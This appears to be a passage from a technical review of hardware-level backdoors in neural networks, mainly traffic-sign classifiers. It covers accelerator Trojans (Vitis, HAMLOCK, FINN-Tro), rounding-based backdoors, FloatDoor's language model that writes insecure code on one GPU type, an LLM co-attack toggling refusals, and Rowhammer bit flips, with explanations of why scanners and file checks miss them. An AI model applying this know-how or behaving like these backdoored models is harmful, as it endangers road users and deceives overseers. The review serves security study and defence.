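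Changing very few parameters can be enough. The researchers changed only the last layer, which calculates each logit as a weighted sum of 1,024 values from the layer before, and they designed the trigger to make one of these values unusually large. As a simplified example, suppose that a stop sign gets a logit of 12 for "stop" and 3 for "right of way", and that this one value is normally 1 but rises to 20 when the trigger is present. The attacker changes the parameter that connects the value to "right of way" from 0 to 0.5. Without the trigger, the "right of way" logit rises to 3.5, and the network still labels the sign "stop". With the trigger, it rises to 13, which is more than 12, so the label changes to "right of way".

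A larger trigger can push the value higher, so the attacker needs to make fewer changes. In the example, the extra 10 points come from the sticker rather than the stop sign, so the same sticker might also make the network classify other signs as right-of-way signs. Both conditions in the formula concern only stop signs, so the formula doesn't require other signs to keep their correct labels. They keep them because the attacker changes so little.

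Trying every combination of parameters would take far too long. Warnecke and colleagues therefore trained the last layer to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ [*ℓ*(*x*, "stop") + *ℓ*(*x* + *T*, "right of way")] + *λ*‖*δ*‖ₚ

The sum runs over all pictures in *F*, and *ℓ* measures how far the network is from giving the desired label. The last term, called regularisation, penalises changes to the parameters; *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *p* determines its form. With *p* = 0, the penalty counts the changes and ignores their size, so a change of 5 adds as much to the penalty as a change of 0.01. With *p* = 1, it adds up the sizes, so the change of 5 adds 500 times as much. With *p* = 2, it is based on the squares of the changes, so large changes count even more. After training, the researchers kept only the changes that the backdoor needed.

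The researchers tested this on VGG-16, a well-known image network from 2014, with pictures from a German traffic-sign collection. The table shows how many parameters had to be changed for the attack to succeed 90 per cent of the time before quantisation. The second column is for an older method they built on.

| Share of the image covered by the trigger | Older method | *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
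|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,339 | 139 | 617 | 813 |
| 2.25 per cent | 1,092 | 13 | 80 | 202 |
| 4 per cent | 87 | 3 | 63 | 74 |
| 6.25 per cent | 60 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

### Why the smallest backdoor fails on the chip

This table counts changes before quantisation, and by that measure *p* = 0 is by far the best choice. But the accelerator works with eight-bit integers, and quantisation turns the two changes in the last row into 43,739. The same happens to the 3, 13 and 139 changes in the rows above.

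The reason is that *p* = 0 leads to few changes but very large ones. Quantisation has to cover the whole range of a layer's parameters with 256 integers, so one extreme parameter stretches the scale for all the others. Suppose the parameters lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The scale factor is then about 0.5/127, or 0.0039, and the converter stores 0.2 as the integer 51. If the attacker raises a single parameter to 2, the scale factor becomes four times as large, and the converter stores 0.2 as 13. The network still calculates with nearly the same number, since 13 times the new scale factor is about 0.205, but almost every stored integer in the layer has changed.

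The Trojan works by replacing stored integers. To use this backdoor, it would have to contain a new copy of almost the whole layer, or about 44,000 bytes. That is a lot to conceal, since it equals 4 per cent of the accelerator's on-chip memory of about 1.1 million bytes.

With *p* = 1, the attacker needs a few more changes, but they are small enough not to alter the scale factor, so seven changes before quantisation are still seven afterwards. The backdoors with *p* = 2 also survive quantisation but need somewhat more changes. Warnecke and colleagues therefore used *p* = 1 for the attack on the chip.

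Quantisation with *p* = 0 altered 43,739 of the last layer's 44,032 weights, one for each combination of 1,024 values and 43 kinds of sign. The abstract equates the 30 parameters replaced on the chip with 0.069 per cent, which is 30 as a share of 43,739, so the percentage refers to the last layer alone. A standard VGG-16 has about 14.7 million parameters even without its final layers, and 30 is only 0.0002 per cent of that. The abstract therefore makes the change look larger than it is in relation to the whole network. The percentage hardly matters for hiding the Trojan, because the space the Trojan needs depends on the number of parameters it has to store.

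Seven is the fewest changes the attacker needed for any of the traffic-sign networks. Three others, whose last layers have four times as many inputs, required between 499 and 654 changes with *p* = 1 and a trigger covering 2.25 per cent of the image. VGG-16 required 80 with the same trigger. But a larger last layer does not always help the defender. Five changes were enough in a face recognition network with more than 10 million parameters in its last layer, with a trigger covering 7 per cent of the image.

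### Results on the device

Warnecke and colleagues then ran the traffic-sign network on a Xilinx development board with the altered accelerator. The trigger covered 6.25 per cent of the image.

Quantisation alone reduced the network's accuracy from 97.43 to 94.49 per cent. With the backdoor, accuracy stayed at about 94 per cent, no matter how many parameters the Trojan replaced. A tester who expected the usual loss from quantisation would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

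The backdoor was weaker on the chip than in the earlier tests. Rounding had shifted the attacker's values too, and seven changes no longer gave a success rate of 90 per cent. The researchers tried up to 100 changes, but the success rate levelled off at about 83 per cent after 40. They considered 30 changes a good compromise between effect and size, although the attack then worked on only 78.15 per cent of stop signs with the trigger. The abstract calls the manipulation reliable, but Gu and colleagues had achieved 90 to 94 per cent by altering only the training pictures, although on a different network and dataset.

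The Trojan increased the size of the accelerator's circuit by 0.24 per cent with 30 changes, and by less than 1 per cent with 100. A car chip usually contains ordinary processors and other circuits as well as an accelerator, so the Trojan's share of the whole chip would be even smaller. It also caused no delay, so nobody could have detected it by timing the network.

Warnecke and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would survive a model update by training the original networks further on 4,400 additional images and checking the backdoor after each of 20 rounds. Its success rate remained high. The Trojan they built responds only to the original network, but they suggest it could be changed to also accept nearly identical parameters, which could keep the backdoor working after a minor update. If the carmaker switched to a network with a different structure, the attacker would have to calculate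 a new backdoor and get into the car's computer again to load it.

### Why file checks and model scanners find nothing

The model file in the car's storage is the one the carmaker signed, and the copy in main memory is also correct. The attacker's values appear only inside the accelerator, after the check. Software outside the chip cannot read them there, so even repeating the check every minute would not detect them.

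Scanners such as Neural Cleanse would also fail, because the model file contains a sound network with no trigger to find. When Amgain and colleagues tested their own attack, Neural Cleanse likewise did not flag the altered models, because they classified pictures with the trigger correctly until they ran on the altered chip. Pruning would not remove the backdoor either, since it is not in the file, but it might change the parameters enough that the Trojan no longer recognised them.

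A defender could instead search for a trigger on the car's own computer, where the network does misread the signs. But this only works after someone has loaded the backdoor. A carmaker that tests every chip on delivery would find nothing, even with a perfect method, because the Trojan would still be empty. Warnecke and colleagues think that monitoring the network's activations during driving might help, but it would slow down the calculations that the accelerator is meant to speed up.

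Inspectors of ordinary chips often compare a suspect circuit with one they know is clean. If the Trojan came with the design, every copy contains it, so there is no clean circuit to compare. Formal verification, a mathematical check that a circuit does what its designers specified, doesn't help if the dishonest party has to carry it out. A defender can still compare the chip's answers with those of a software copy or examine the circuit itself, but both take much more work than checking a file.

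### How practical the attack is

Warnecke and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration under real-world conditions. They ran the network on a commercial accelerator but did not test it under road conditions.

The researchers tested the attack on still pictures, each showing a single sign and scaled to 200 by 200 pixels. They did not test it on pictures of a whole street, where the system must first find the sign, or on a series of frames. They also did not connect the network to a vehicle or a simulator, so their results do not show how often a car would fail to stop.

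The trigger is also fairly large, at 50 by 50 pixels, or a quarter of the picture's width. If a stop sign 75 cm across nearly fills the picture, the sticker would be about 20 cm square, much larger than the Post-it note in BadNets. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that people would notice large triggers on real signs more easily. A sticker about 12 cm square would cover 2.25 per cent of the picture, but the attacker would then need 80 parameter changes before quantisation instead of seven. The pattern was also present only in the image files. Doan and colleagues found that digitally trained triggers carry over poorly to real signs, so a printed sticker might well do worse than 78 per cent.

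The researchers chose an FPGA because it was accessible to them, but most cars run their networks on ASICs. They argue that the attack would carry over easily, citing Google's TPU, an ASIC with a similar structure.

This is plausible for the swapping circuit but less certain for the loading stage. In the demonstration, the researchers put the attacker's parameters into the Trojan by reconfiguring the FPGA and did not build a separate way to load them. A Trojan in an ASIC would need rewritable memory and a hidden route for writing to it, and Warnecke and colleagues agree that it would have to be programmable. The 0.24 per cent does not include these parts, which would probably be small because 30 parameters take up very little space. The researchers did not measure them or test whether an inspector would notice the hidden route.

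Cars that do use FPGAs could be easier targets. An attacker who gains control of the file that configures the chip can insert the Trojan after the car has been sold, without an accomplice at the factory. Manufacturers encrypt these files, but Warnecke and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers broke the protection.

The biggest obstacle to attacking an ASIC is that the attacker needs access twice, first to the chip's design or manufacture and later to the finished car. The researchers concede that they assume a very capable attacker, but they believe states and multinational corporations could carry out the attack. They mention military and aerospace systems as targets that might justify the effort. They also point out that governments already spend large sums to bring chip production under their control, which suggests that governments take the danger of tampering seriously.

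Their reply makes the attack plausible for a state, but they do not explain why an attacker would choose it over a simpler one. Anyone who can write to the car's computer during the loading stage may also be able to replace the model file, which requires no hardware Trojan. The Trojan is worth the extra effort only if the car rejects altered files or the attacker expects investigators to examine the file after a crash.

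Later attacks avoid some of these demands. *FINN-Tro* (2026) also leaves the model and its parameters untouched, but its trigger is a counter, so the attacker does not have to put anything on a sign. The Trojan was inserted while software was generating an accelerator for a particular network, so the network already existed, as in the proposals of 2018. In tests on an FPGA board, it reduced the network's accuracy as intended and hardly affected its speed. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a study from Rieck's group, describes an attack that needs no tampered chip. It alters a model so that the model labels a chosen image differently on different normal chips.

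## Attacks that pass every test of the model alone

Engineers can test a network in a data centre by replaying recorded drives much faster than a car could drive them. A public repository that scans models for backdoors is unlikely to have the car chips they will run on. Both kinds of test are useful only if the network behaves the same way on the car's chip, and three studies describe attacks that make it behave differently there.

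| Study | Change to the model | Change to the chip | Condition for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amgain and colleagues | A few neurons signal the trigger | A circuit reads the signal and changes the logits | A small square in the picture |
| *FINN-Tro* | None | A circuit counts images and changes the logits | A set number of processed images |
| Möller and colleagues | Small changes to the parameters | None | One chosen picture on one type of chip |

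### HAMLOCK

A conventional backdoored model both recognises the trigger and produces the wrong label, so a scanner can look for the connection between the two. In HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, the model only recognises the trigger, and the chip produces the wrong label.

The attacker changes the model so that one neuron outputs an unusually high value when the trigger is in the image. This has almost no effect on the model's own answer. A small circuit inside the accelerator adds a large number to the logit of the target class when the neuron's value exceeds a threshold.

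Suppose a stop sign with a sticker gets a logit of 12 for "stop" and 3 for "right of way", and the sticker raises the marked neuron from below 1 to 8. On a clean chip, the neuron's higher value makes no difference, and the car records a stop sign. On the altered chip, the circuit adds 15 to the "right of way" logit, raising it to 18, so the car records a right-of-way sign.

This overcomes the main weakness of the 2018 designs, because the network, rather than the circuit, recognises the sticker in different pictures. HAMLOCK's circuit only has to compare one number with another, or three numbers in a version that spreads the signal over three layers.

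The attacker in this study is a company that builds a custom accelerator for a customer's network. The customer may have downloaded a model that someone had already altered, or may train a sound network and send it to the chip company, which then alters it. Amgain and colleagues leave out general-purpose processors such as the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most networks are trained. On an accelerator that runs many different networks, the attacker would also have to control the software that assigns calculations to the chip's circuits, so that the marked neurons end up where the Trojan can read them.

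Unlike the Trojan in the Vitis accelerator, HAMLOCK changes the model's parameters, so the altered file no longer matches the hash of the original. But a chip company that converts a network for its hardware has a good reason to deliver a different file, and the customer can rarely read the parameters back from a finished device. A hash would help only if the customer converted the network and the chip rejected any file without the customer's signature.

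#### Results on traffic signs

Amgain and colleagues tested HAMLOCK on four image datasets, including one of 43 kinds of German traffic signs. They tested two versions with a single marked neuron, and the table shows the one that reduced accuracy more. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Marked neurons | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success on a clean chip | Success on the Trojan chip |
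|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 97.0 |

The attack reduced accuracy by at most 1.0 percentage point. The circuit always adds enough to beat every other logit, which helps explain the perfect scores. The success rate therefore measures how reliably the marked neuron separates pictures with the trigger from pictures without it. The three-neuron version fails if any of the three values stays below its threshold.

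The attacker needs very few pictures to prepare the model. In a test on small photographs, the three-neuron version worked 70 per cent of the time after calibration with five pictures and 98 per cent with 500.

The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. If a stop sign 75 cm across filled the picture, the square would be about 7 cm wide, much smaller than the sticker the Vitis Trojan needed. However, Amgain and colleagues pasted the square into a corner of the image file, always at the same size. A real sticker would appear to grow and move across the picture as the car approached. The square also caused every kind of sign to get the same wrong label. Amgain and colleagues describe a version that would treat each kind of sign differently, but they did not test it on signs.

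#### The defences tried

The MNTD scanner, like Neural Cleanse, flagged none of the altered models. This is weak evidence that HAMLOCK can evade detection, because both scanners also missed DFBA, an ordinary software-level backdoor included for comparison.

IBD-PSC and TED look for suspicious pictures while the model runs. On the VGG-16 traffic-sign network, IBD-PSC flagged all of the pictures with DFBA's trigger and 8.7 per cent of ordinary pictures. Against HAMLOCK, it flagged 10.8 per cent of the pictures with the trigger and 10.7 per cent of the ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing. TED gave similar results. Both methods examined the model on a clean chip, where a picture with HAMLOCK's trigger gets the correct label and looks like any other.

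Retraining did not help much either. Even when Amgain and colleagues gave the defender correctly labelled pictures containing the exact trigger, the single-neuron attack still worked every time, because the model already labelled those pictures correctly, which left nothing for retraining to correct. The three-neuron attack on traffic signs still worked in 90 to 95 per cent of cases after various kinds of retraining and pruning.

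According to the abstract, HAMLOCK evades such defences without being adapted to them, but the single-neuron attack did need a change to survive pruning. Amgain and colleagues kept the marked neuron somewhat active at all times, because pruning would otherwise have removed it.

#### A circuit that nobody has manufactured

The circuit exists only as a design, so the success rates with the Trojan presumably come from simulating its effect. Amgain and colleagues used commercial software to synthesise the circuit, translating the design into standard components and estimating their area and power. The estimates are for a 45-nanometre process, an older generation of chip manufacturing.

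The single-neuron circuit takes up about 71 square micrometres in any accelerator, so its relative overhead depends mainly on the accelerator's size. In the large accelerator for ResNet-18, the Trojan added about 0.01 per cent or less to area and power. In the very compact one for VGG-16, it added 0.08 to 0.10 per cent to the area and 1.1 to 3.4 per cent to the power.

Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests. They argue that no tester could try enough inputs to set it off by chance and that normal variation between chips would hide its power consumption. This is plausible for the larger accelerator but less obvious for one that uses 3.4 per cent more power with the Trojan. The design also relies on 32-bit floating-point numbers. Most car chips use eight-bit integers, so attacking them would require a different circuit and new tests.

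HAMLOCK's circuit can also combine conditions. In a small experiment with two squares in different corners of the picture, the attack worked every time both squares were present and never with just one. Amgain and colleagues suggested other conditions, such as a certain sign in fog or a certain mileage, but tested neither.

### FINN-Tro

*FINN-Tro* reports tests of a trigger based on use. FINN is a free tool that turns a quantised network into the design of an FPGA accelerator. The attacker controls part of the tool, for example as one of its dishonest developers, and makes it add a Trojan to the accelerator's last layer, which outputs the logits. The attacker does not need to see the network or its training data, so one altered copy of the tool could put a Trojan into every accelerator generated with it.

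The Trojan counts the images that the accelerator processes. In periodic mode it changes the logits of every *N*th image, and in persistent mode it changes the logits of the *N*th image and every image after it. It can raise or lower the logit of one class, or swap the logits of two classes.

The tests used two datasets with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). *N* was 5 in every test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

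| Change to the logits | MNIST, every fifth image | MNIST, from the fifth image on | CIFAR-10, every fifth image | CIFAR-10, from the fifth image on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96 | 92.96 | 84.19 | 84.19 |
| Raise one class | 76.20 | 10.12 | 69.80 | 10.00 |
| Swap two classes | 89.67 | 74.74 | 81.38 | 68.97 |
| Lower one class | 91.43 | 84.33 | 83.29 | 78.84 |

Most of these numbers reflect the share of images in a single class. When the Trojan raises the score of one class on every image, the accelerator gives every image the same label. About a tenth of the images belong to that class, so accuracy falls to about 10 per cent. A car with this fault would give every object the same label, and the failure would be very visible.

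Swapping two classes would be harder to notice. It affects only two of the ten classes, so accuracy falls by about a fifth. In a network that recognizes 43 kinds of sign, swapping "stop" with "right of way" would leave the other 41 unchanged.

The Trojan used up to 6.7 per cent more of the FPGA's logic elements on the digit network and up to 2.5 per cent more on the larger photograph network. Both figures are well above the Vitis Trojan's 0.24 per cent, although the overhead shrinks as the network grows. Measuring power would not have revealed the Trojan, since 10 of the 12 altered designs used slightly less power than the clean one.

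#### Why the tool's own check misses it

FINN converts a network in stages, and a mistake at any stage can change the result. *Functional Verification*, a page of FINN's documentation, therefore recommends checking the network by simulation along the way, first in Python, then in C++, and finally with the generated circuit. The tool runs an input through each version and compares the output with the correct answer. FINN's *Command Line Entry* recommends using a single input because simulating a large network can be slow.

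Suppose the Trojan counts images and activates on the fifth. Each check starts from a fresh state, with the counter at zero, and runs one image. The counter reaches one, the output is correct, and the accelerator passes. An engineer could repeat the check with a thousand different images, and the counter would never get past one.

The check is meant to find bugs and unsupported features, according to the documentation, and it works well for errors that occur on every image. The engineer would have to run many images in a row without a reset to catch a count-based Trojan.

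When *N* is 5, an ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would reveal most versions at once. *FINN-Tro* notes that an attacker could choose a larger number. But testing on the board is much faster than simulation. The photograph accelerator processed almost 2,000 images a second, so it could process a day of frames from one camera, about 2.6 million, in 22 minutes. An accelerator in a car has less spare capacity, because its network is far larger and it must keep up with several cameras.

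### What a count-based trigger would mean for a fleet

A counter can trigger the Trojan without anyone at the roadside, so it could make many cars fail at around the same time. The timing depends on whether the Trojan keeps its count when the power goes off. A simple counter resets to zero. An accelerator with one camera processes 108,000 frames an hour at 30 frames a second, so a counter set to 540,000 frames would cause the fault after five hours of continuous operation. Most private cars would never reach that count because their owners switch them off sooner.

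A robotaxi company, however, may start hundreds of cars at about six in the morning and run them all day. If the cars all started within ten minutes of each other, they would reach the count and begin to fail over a similar period at about eleven. Control room staff who can help only one stranded car at a time could not cope with that.

If the Trojan stored its count permanently, the failures would be more spread out. A count of 10.8 million corresponds to 100 hours of driving. A robotaxi that runs 16 hours a day would reach that count in just over six days, and a private car driven for an hour a day would reach it in 100 days. Permanent storage would also make the Trojan larger and easier to find, and neither *FINN-Tro* nor HAMLOCK includes it.

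The attacker cannot choose where the car will be when the fault starts. When the count is reached, the car may be on a motorway with no stop sign for miles, so a periodic fault would usually do nothing. Even at a junction, the tracking software would probably filter out one wrong frame in five. A persistent fault is more dangerous because it affects every frame and is still present when the car reaches the next stop sign. Such a trigger suits someone who wants to disrupt a whole company or city, but is of little use against a particular passenger.

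It also makes the fault hard to reproduce. If an investigator restarts the computer after a crash, a simple counter resets to zero, and the car reads the same stop sign correctly for another five hours.

### Backdoors that need no altered chip

HAMLOCK and FINN-Tro both require a dishonest party somewhere in the chip's supply chain. Möller and colleagues showed in January 2026 that an attacker can get a similar effect from normal chips, because different chips round numbers differently.

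A computer stores a floating-point number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Chips divide long sums among their circuits in different ways, so they add numbers in different orders and can get slightly different results. Möller and colleagues give the example of a 100-by-100 grid in which every number is 0.01. The squares of these numbers add up to exactly 1, but NVIDIA's A100 GPU calculates about 0.99999994, and its successor, the H100, about 0.99999905.

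Differences this small almost never change a label. If a network gives "stop" a logit of 9.1 and "speed limit" 4.0, an error in the sixth decimal place does not change the label. The attacker therefore chooses one picture and adjusts the model until its two highest logits for that picture are almost equal. Further small adjustments then make one GPU output one label and another GPU output the other, while the rest of the model hardly changes.

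Möller and colleagues describe a scenario in which a customer tests a model on smaller machines and then uses it on more powerful ones. The model labels the attacker's chosen picture correctly in the tests but incorrectly in service. If investigators later run the same picture through the same model file on a test machine, they get the correct label again.

#### How often it worked

Möller and colleagues tested three image networks on five NVIDIA GPU set-ups for data centres and workstations, including an A100 split by software into smaller virtual GPUs. For each pair of set-ups, they picked 100 pictures at random and tried to build a backdoor for each picture. Their success rate is the share of these attempts that produced a working backdoor, so it is not comparable with HAMLOCK's 100 per cent, which is the share of triggered pictures that got the wrong label.

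The attacks succeeded in at least 94 per cent of attempts for every network and hardware pair except ResNet-18 on the ordinary and divided A100, which gave identical results down to the last digit. The altered models typically kept 99.8 per cent of their original accuracy.

The attack became harder with more pictures, because the attacker had to balance each one between two labels without spoiling the model. Möller and colleagues still succeeded more than half the time with four pictures, but not with five. They could also make the model answer wrongly on one chosen GPU and correctly on all the others. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts for most combinations of network and GPU, and in 64 to 69 per cent for one network on three of the GPUs.

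A backdoor for one exact picture is of little use against a moving car, because two consecutive frames from the car's camera differ by much more than the backdoor can tolerate. The backdoors worked only if noise changed the picture by no more than about 1,000 steps between neighbouring floating-point numbers. With 32-bit numbers, that is far less than one brightness level in an ordinary photograph. The Trojan that Clements and Lao proposed in 2018 is of little use against a moving car for the same reason.

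Car chips may also give the attacker smaller numerical differences to exploit. The study tested only floating-point formats, and none of its five set-ups included a car chip. Sums of integers come out the same in any order, so a network quantised to eight-bit integers should differ less from chip to chip, although rescaling the numbers between layers can still involve rounding.

#### Extending the attack to any input

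The restriction to a single picture does not apply to every kind of model. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, trained a language model to amplify the rounding differences until it could detect which type of chip it was running on, whatever the user typed. They then trained it to behave differently on one type of chip. When asked to write difficult programs, the model produced code with security holes 49.0 per cent of the time on an A100 and 15.7 per cent on an H200, a newer GPU. Before the second step of training, the rate was 11.8 per cent.

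A simpler version only added an invisible mark to each answer to show which chip had produced it, and the mark was correct in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. It worked on various combinations of GPUs, Google's accelerators and ordinary processors. Loose and colleagues did not test a driving model, but some driving systems already use models that answer questions in words and are built in much the same way as those tested.

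#### Defences that change the numbers

Both kinds of backdoor depend on tiny numerical differences, so small changes to the model can destroy them. Möller and colleagues trained their altered models a little further on clean pictures. After one step, 0 to 6 per cent of the backdoors still worked, depending on the network, and after three steps fewer than 1 per cent did. They recommend this defence over the others they tried.

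Running a 32-bit model partly in a shorter number format left 10 to 25 per cent of the backdoors working. Processing several copies of the picture together removed nearly all the backdoors on some combinations of model and GPU and hardly any on others.

Loose and colleagues found that either removing the smallest tenth of the parameters or running the whole model in 32-bit numbers reduced the invisible-mark attack's success rate from 100 to below 1 per cent. The attack by Möller and colleagues worked well in 32 bits, but they had built their backdoors for that format. In both studies, changing the model's numbers after the attacker had finished weakened the backdoor. A carmaker that quantises a purchased network itself may therefore destroy such a backdoor without knowing it was there, although neither team tested this. Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects a particular defence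 might find a way around it.

None of this helps against *FINN-Tro*, which does not depend on the model's parameters, and retraining hardly weakened HAMLOCK.

### Testing the chip that will be used

Loose and colleagues describe the weakness as a gap between the time of checking and the time of use. Here the file can stay the same while the computer running it changes, whereas in ordinary computer security the phrase usually refers to a file that someone changes after the check. A carmaker therefore needs to repeat its acceptance tests on the computer it will install, with the same software and settings. The settings matter because two of the networks that Möller and colleagues tested gave different results on an A100 after software divided it into virtual GPUs.

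An ordinary accuracy test on the right chip would expose a Trojan that acts from the fifth image on, but it would miss HAMLOCK unless the test images happened to contain the trigger.

Amgain and colleagues tested the complete system, with the Trojan active, using two methods that need only its inputs and outputs. On the VGG-16 traffic-sign network, STRIP flagged 7.7 per cent of pictures with the single-neuron trigger and 7.9 per cent of ordinary ones. BBCaL raised more alarms but was no more accurate. Both methods did just as badly against DFBA, the ordinary software-level backdoor, so the result may reflect the limits of these two methods more than the limits of testing complete systems.

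*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), a later study by part of the same team, extended HAMLOCK to language models with more mixed results. One backdoor made a model refuse harmless requests. On a clean chip, the model refused 3.3 per cent of requests containing the trigger, about the same as an unaltered model. With the Trojan active, it refused 99.9 per cent. Another backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. BEAT, a detection method that examines only the model's answers, caught this backdoor 93 to 97 per cent of the time if the harmful text began with the first word. If the model began with an ordinary refusal and switched to harmful text after 32 words or word fragments, BEAT caught it at most 12 per cent of the time.

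Defenders also have less access to a finished chip than to a model file. IBD-PSC and TED, the methods that worked best against DFBA, require access to the model's internals. A carmaker can provide that access in a data centre, but HAMLOCK is inactive there. On the finished chip, where the backdoor works, the carmaker usually sees only the inputs and the labels. It could ask the supplier for a way to read the internal values from the chip, but a dishonest supplier could falsify those readings.

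## Backdoors created after sale through memory faults and firmware

A network can acquire a backdoor even if every supplier is honest. The accelerator reads the network's parameters from main memory, and an attacker can change them there after the computer has checked the signature on the model file. The attacker needs access only to the finished computer and can make the change through a physical weakness in the memory chips or through the low-level software that controls the hardware. The Trojan in the Vitis accelerator does not change main memory, but someone has to build it into the circuit.

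### How Rowhammer changes a stored number

Main memory usually consists of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the computer has to renew it, typically every 64 milliseconds in common DDR3 and DDR4 memory. The cells sit in tightly packed rows. When a program accesses one row again and again, the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits change before the next renewal. The program can cause these changes without writing to those rows or having permission to write to them. Memory makers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and renew their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

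A changed bit cannot take an eight-bit parameter outside its fixed range, but it can make a floating-point one enormous. For eight-bit parameters, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, give the formula

*W* = (−128*b*₇ + 64*b*₆ + 32*b*₅ + 16*b*₄ + 8*b*₃ + 4*b*₂ + 2*b*₁ + *b*₀) × Δ,

where each *b* is a bit and Δ is the scale factor. Suppose Δ is 0.01 and the memory holds 42, or 00101010 in binary, so that the parameter is 0.42. If *b*₆ changes from 0 to 1, the parameter rises to 1.06. If *b*₇ changes, it falls to −0.86, and if *b*₀ changes, it becomes 0.43.

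A 16-bit floating-point number has the value

*W* = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *m*/1024),

where *s* is one bit for the sign, *e* is a five-bit exponent and *m* is a ten-bit fraction. The number 0.42 is about 2⁻² × 1.68, so *e* is 13, or 01101 in binary. If the first of these five bits changes to 1, *e* becomes 29, and the parameter becomes 2¹⁴ × 1.68, or about 27,500. A neuron that multiplies this parameter by an input of 2 adds 55,000 to a total that might otherwise be about 10, and nothing else in the image can then affect the result. The last bit of *m*, by contrast, would change the parameter by only about 0.0002.

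### GPUHammer and general damage

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. They found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tried on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The same method flipped no bits on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

They used four of the eight bits against five well-known image networks with 16-bit parameters. Two of the four fell on the first bit of the exponent, and changing either one reduced average accuracy from 71 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy, falling from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent, which is the source of the paper's figure of up to 80 per cent. The other two bits fell in the fraction and had almost no effect.

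These are the worst results from 50 attempts for each network and bit, with a different parameter in the vulnerable place each time, but for one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of the average accuracy. Networks with 32-bit parameters suffered little because none of the eight bits fell on the first bit of a 32-bit exponent.

GPUHammer damages a network so that it gets almost every picture wrong. The attack has no trigger and no target class, so it does not create a backdoor. A car running the damaged network would fail to recognise nearly everything in front of it, and its engineers would notice at once. Memory faults are poorly suited to the selective changes that a backdoor requires.

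### What error-correcting memory can stop

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, one byte of check bits appears to cover 16 bytes of data, which lets the card repair one changed bit in that group and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that this would stop GPUHammer, but would use about 6.5 per cent of the memory and cause a slowdown of 3 to 10 per cent. NVIDIA recommended turning error correction on.

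A year later, a team with three of the same authors got past it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction switched off. Two bits changed in the same 16-byte group in 387 cases, and three bits did in two cases. When three bits change, error correction can "repair" the data to a wrong value without raising an alarm.

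With error correction on, the A6000 had about one error an hour that it could detect but not correct. Each of these errors disabled the card until someone reset it. A car computer that responded the same way would lose its vision network while driving, which would be dangerous but easy to notice.

Two undetected three-bit changes across four cards are far too few to build a backdoor that needs dozens of altered bits, so error correction remains a serious obstacle to placing a backdoor with Rowhammer alone. But GPUThor also corrupted the tables that control access to memory and let an ordinary program take over the whole computer, even with error correction on. An attacker with that much control can write new parameters directly, and the memory will store correct check bits for them.

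The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers found no changed bits in two other types of graphics memory, HBM and GDDR7, and that they see no complete fix without new hardware. *Phoenix*, an attack on DDR5, a newer type of ordinary computer memory, changed bits in all 15 devices tested. Its developers at ETH Zürich told The Hacker News (2025) that the error correction built into those chips does not stop Rowhammer.

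### ROBBIN

Earlier researchers designed backdoors that need very few changed bits. OneFlip, published in 2025, needs only one in a network with 32-bit parameters. But an attacker cannot freely choose which bits to change, because only some memory cells are weak enough to flip and their locations differ on every memory module. Hammering a row to change one bit also usually changes others, and an unwanted change in a parameter's exponent can ruin the network.

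Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. On VGG-16 with 32-bit parameters, its success rate ranged from 70.1 to 85.6 per cent. It reduced clean accuracy from about 93 per cent to 75.2, 52.5 and 66.7 per cent on the three modules, a drop that a customer would notice.

ROBBIN designs the backdoor around the faults that a particular memory module produces. When it estimates how the altered network will behave, it counts every changed bit, including unintended ones, so the extra changes become part of the backdoor. Before the attack begins, it rejects combinations of changes that would damage the network too much.

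The main tests used the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, meant to make the network label any picture a bird. ROBBIN succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on all three modules, for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and in both number formats. Accuracy on pictures without the patch, called clean accuracy, stayed above 83 per cent. It fell by only about two percentage points for the eight-bit VGG-16 and by about five for ResNet-20 in either format. Attacking the eight-bit networks required changing between 70 and 434 bits. Roy and colleagues also attacked an eight-bit ResNet-50 trained on the much larger ImageNet. The attack succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 88.8 to 84.9 per cent.

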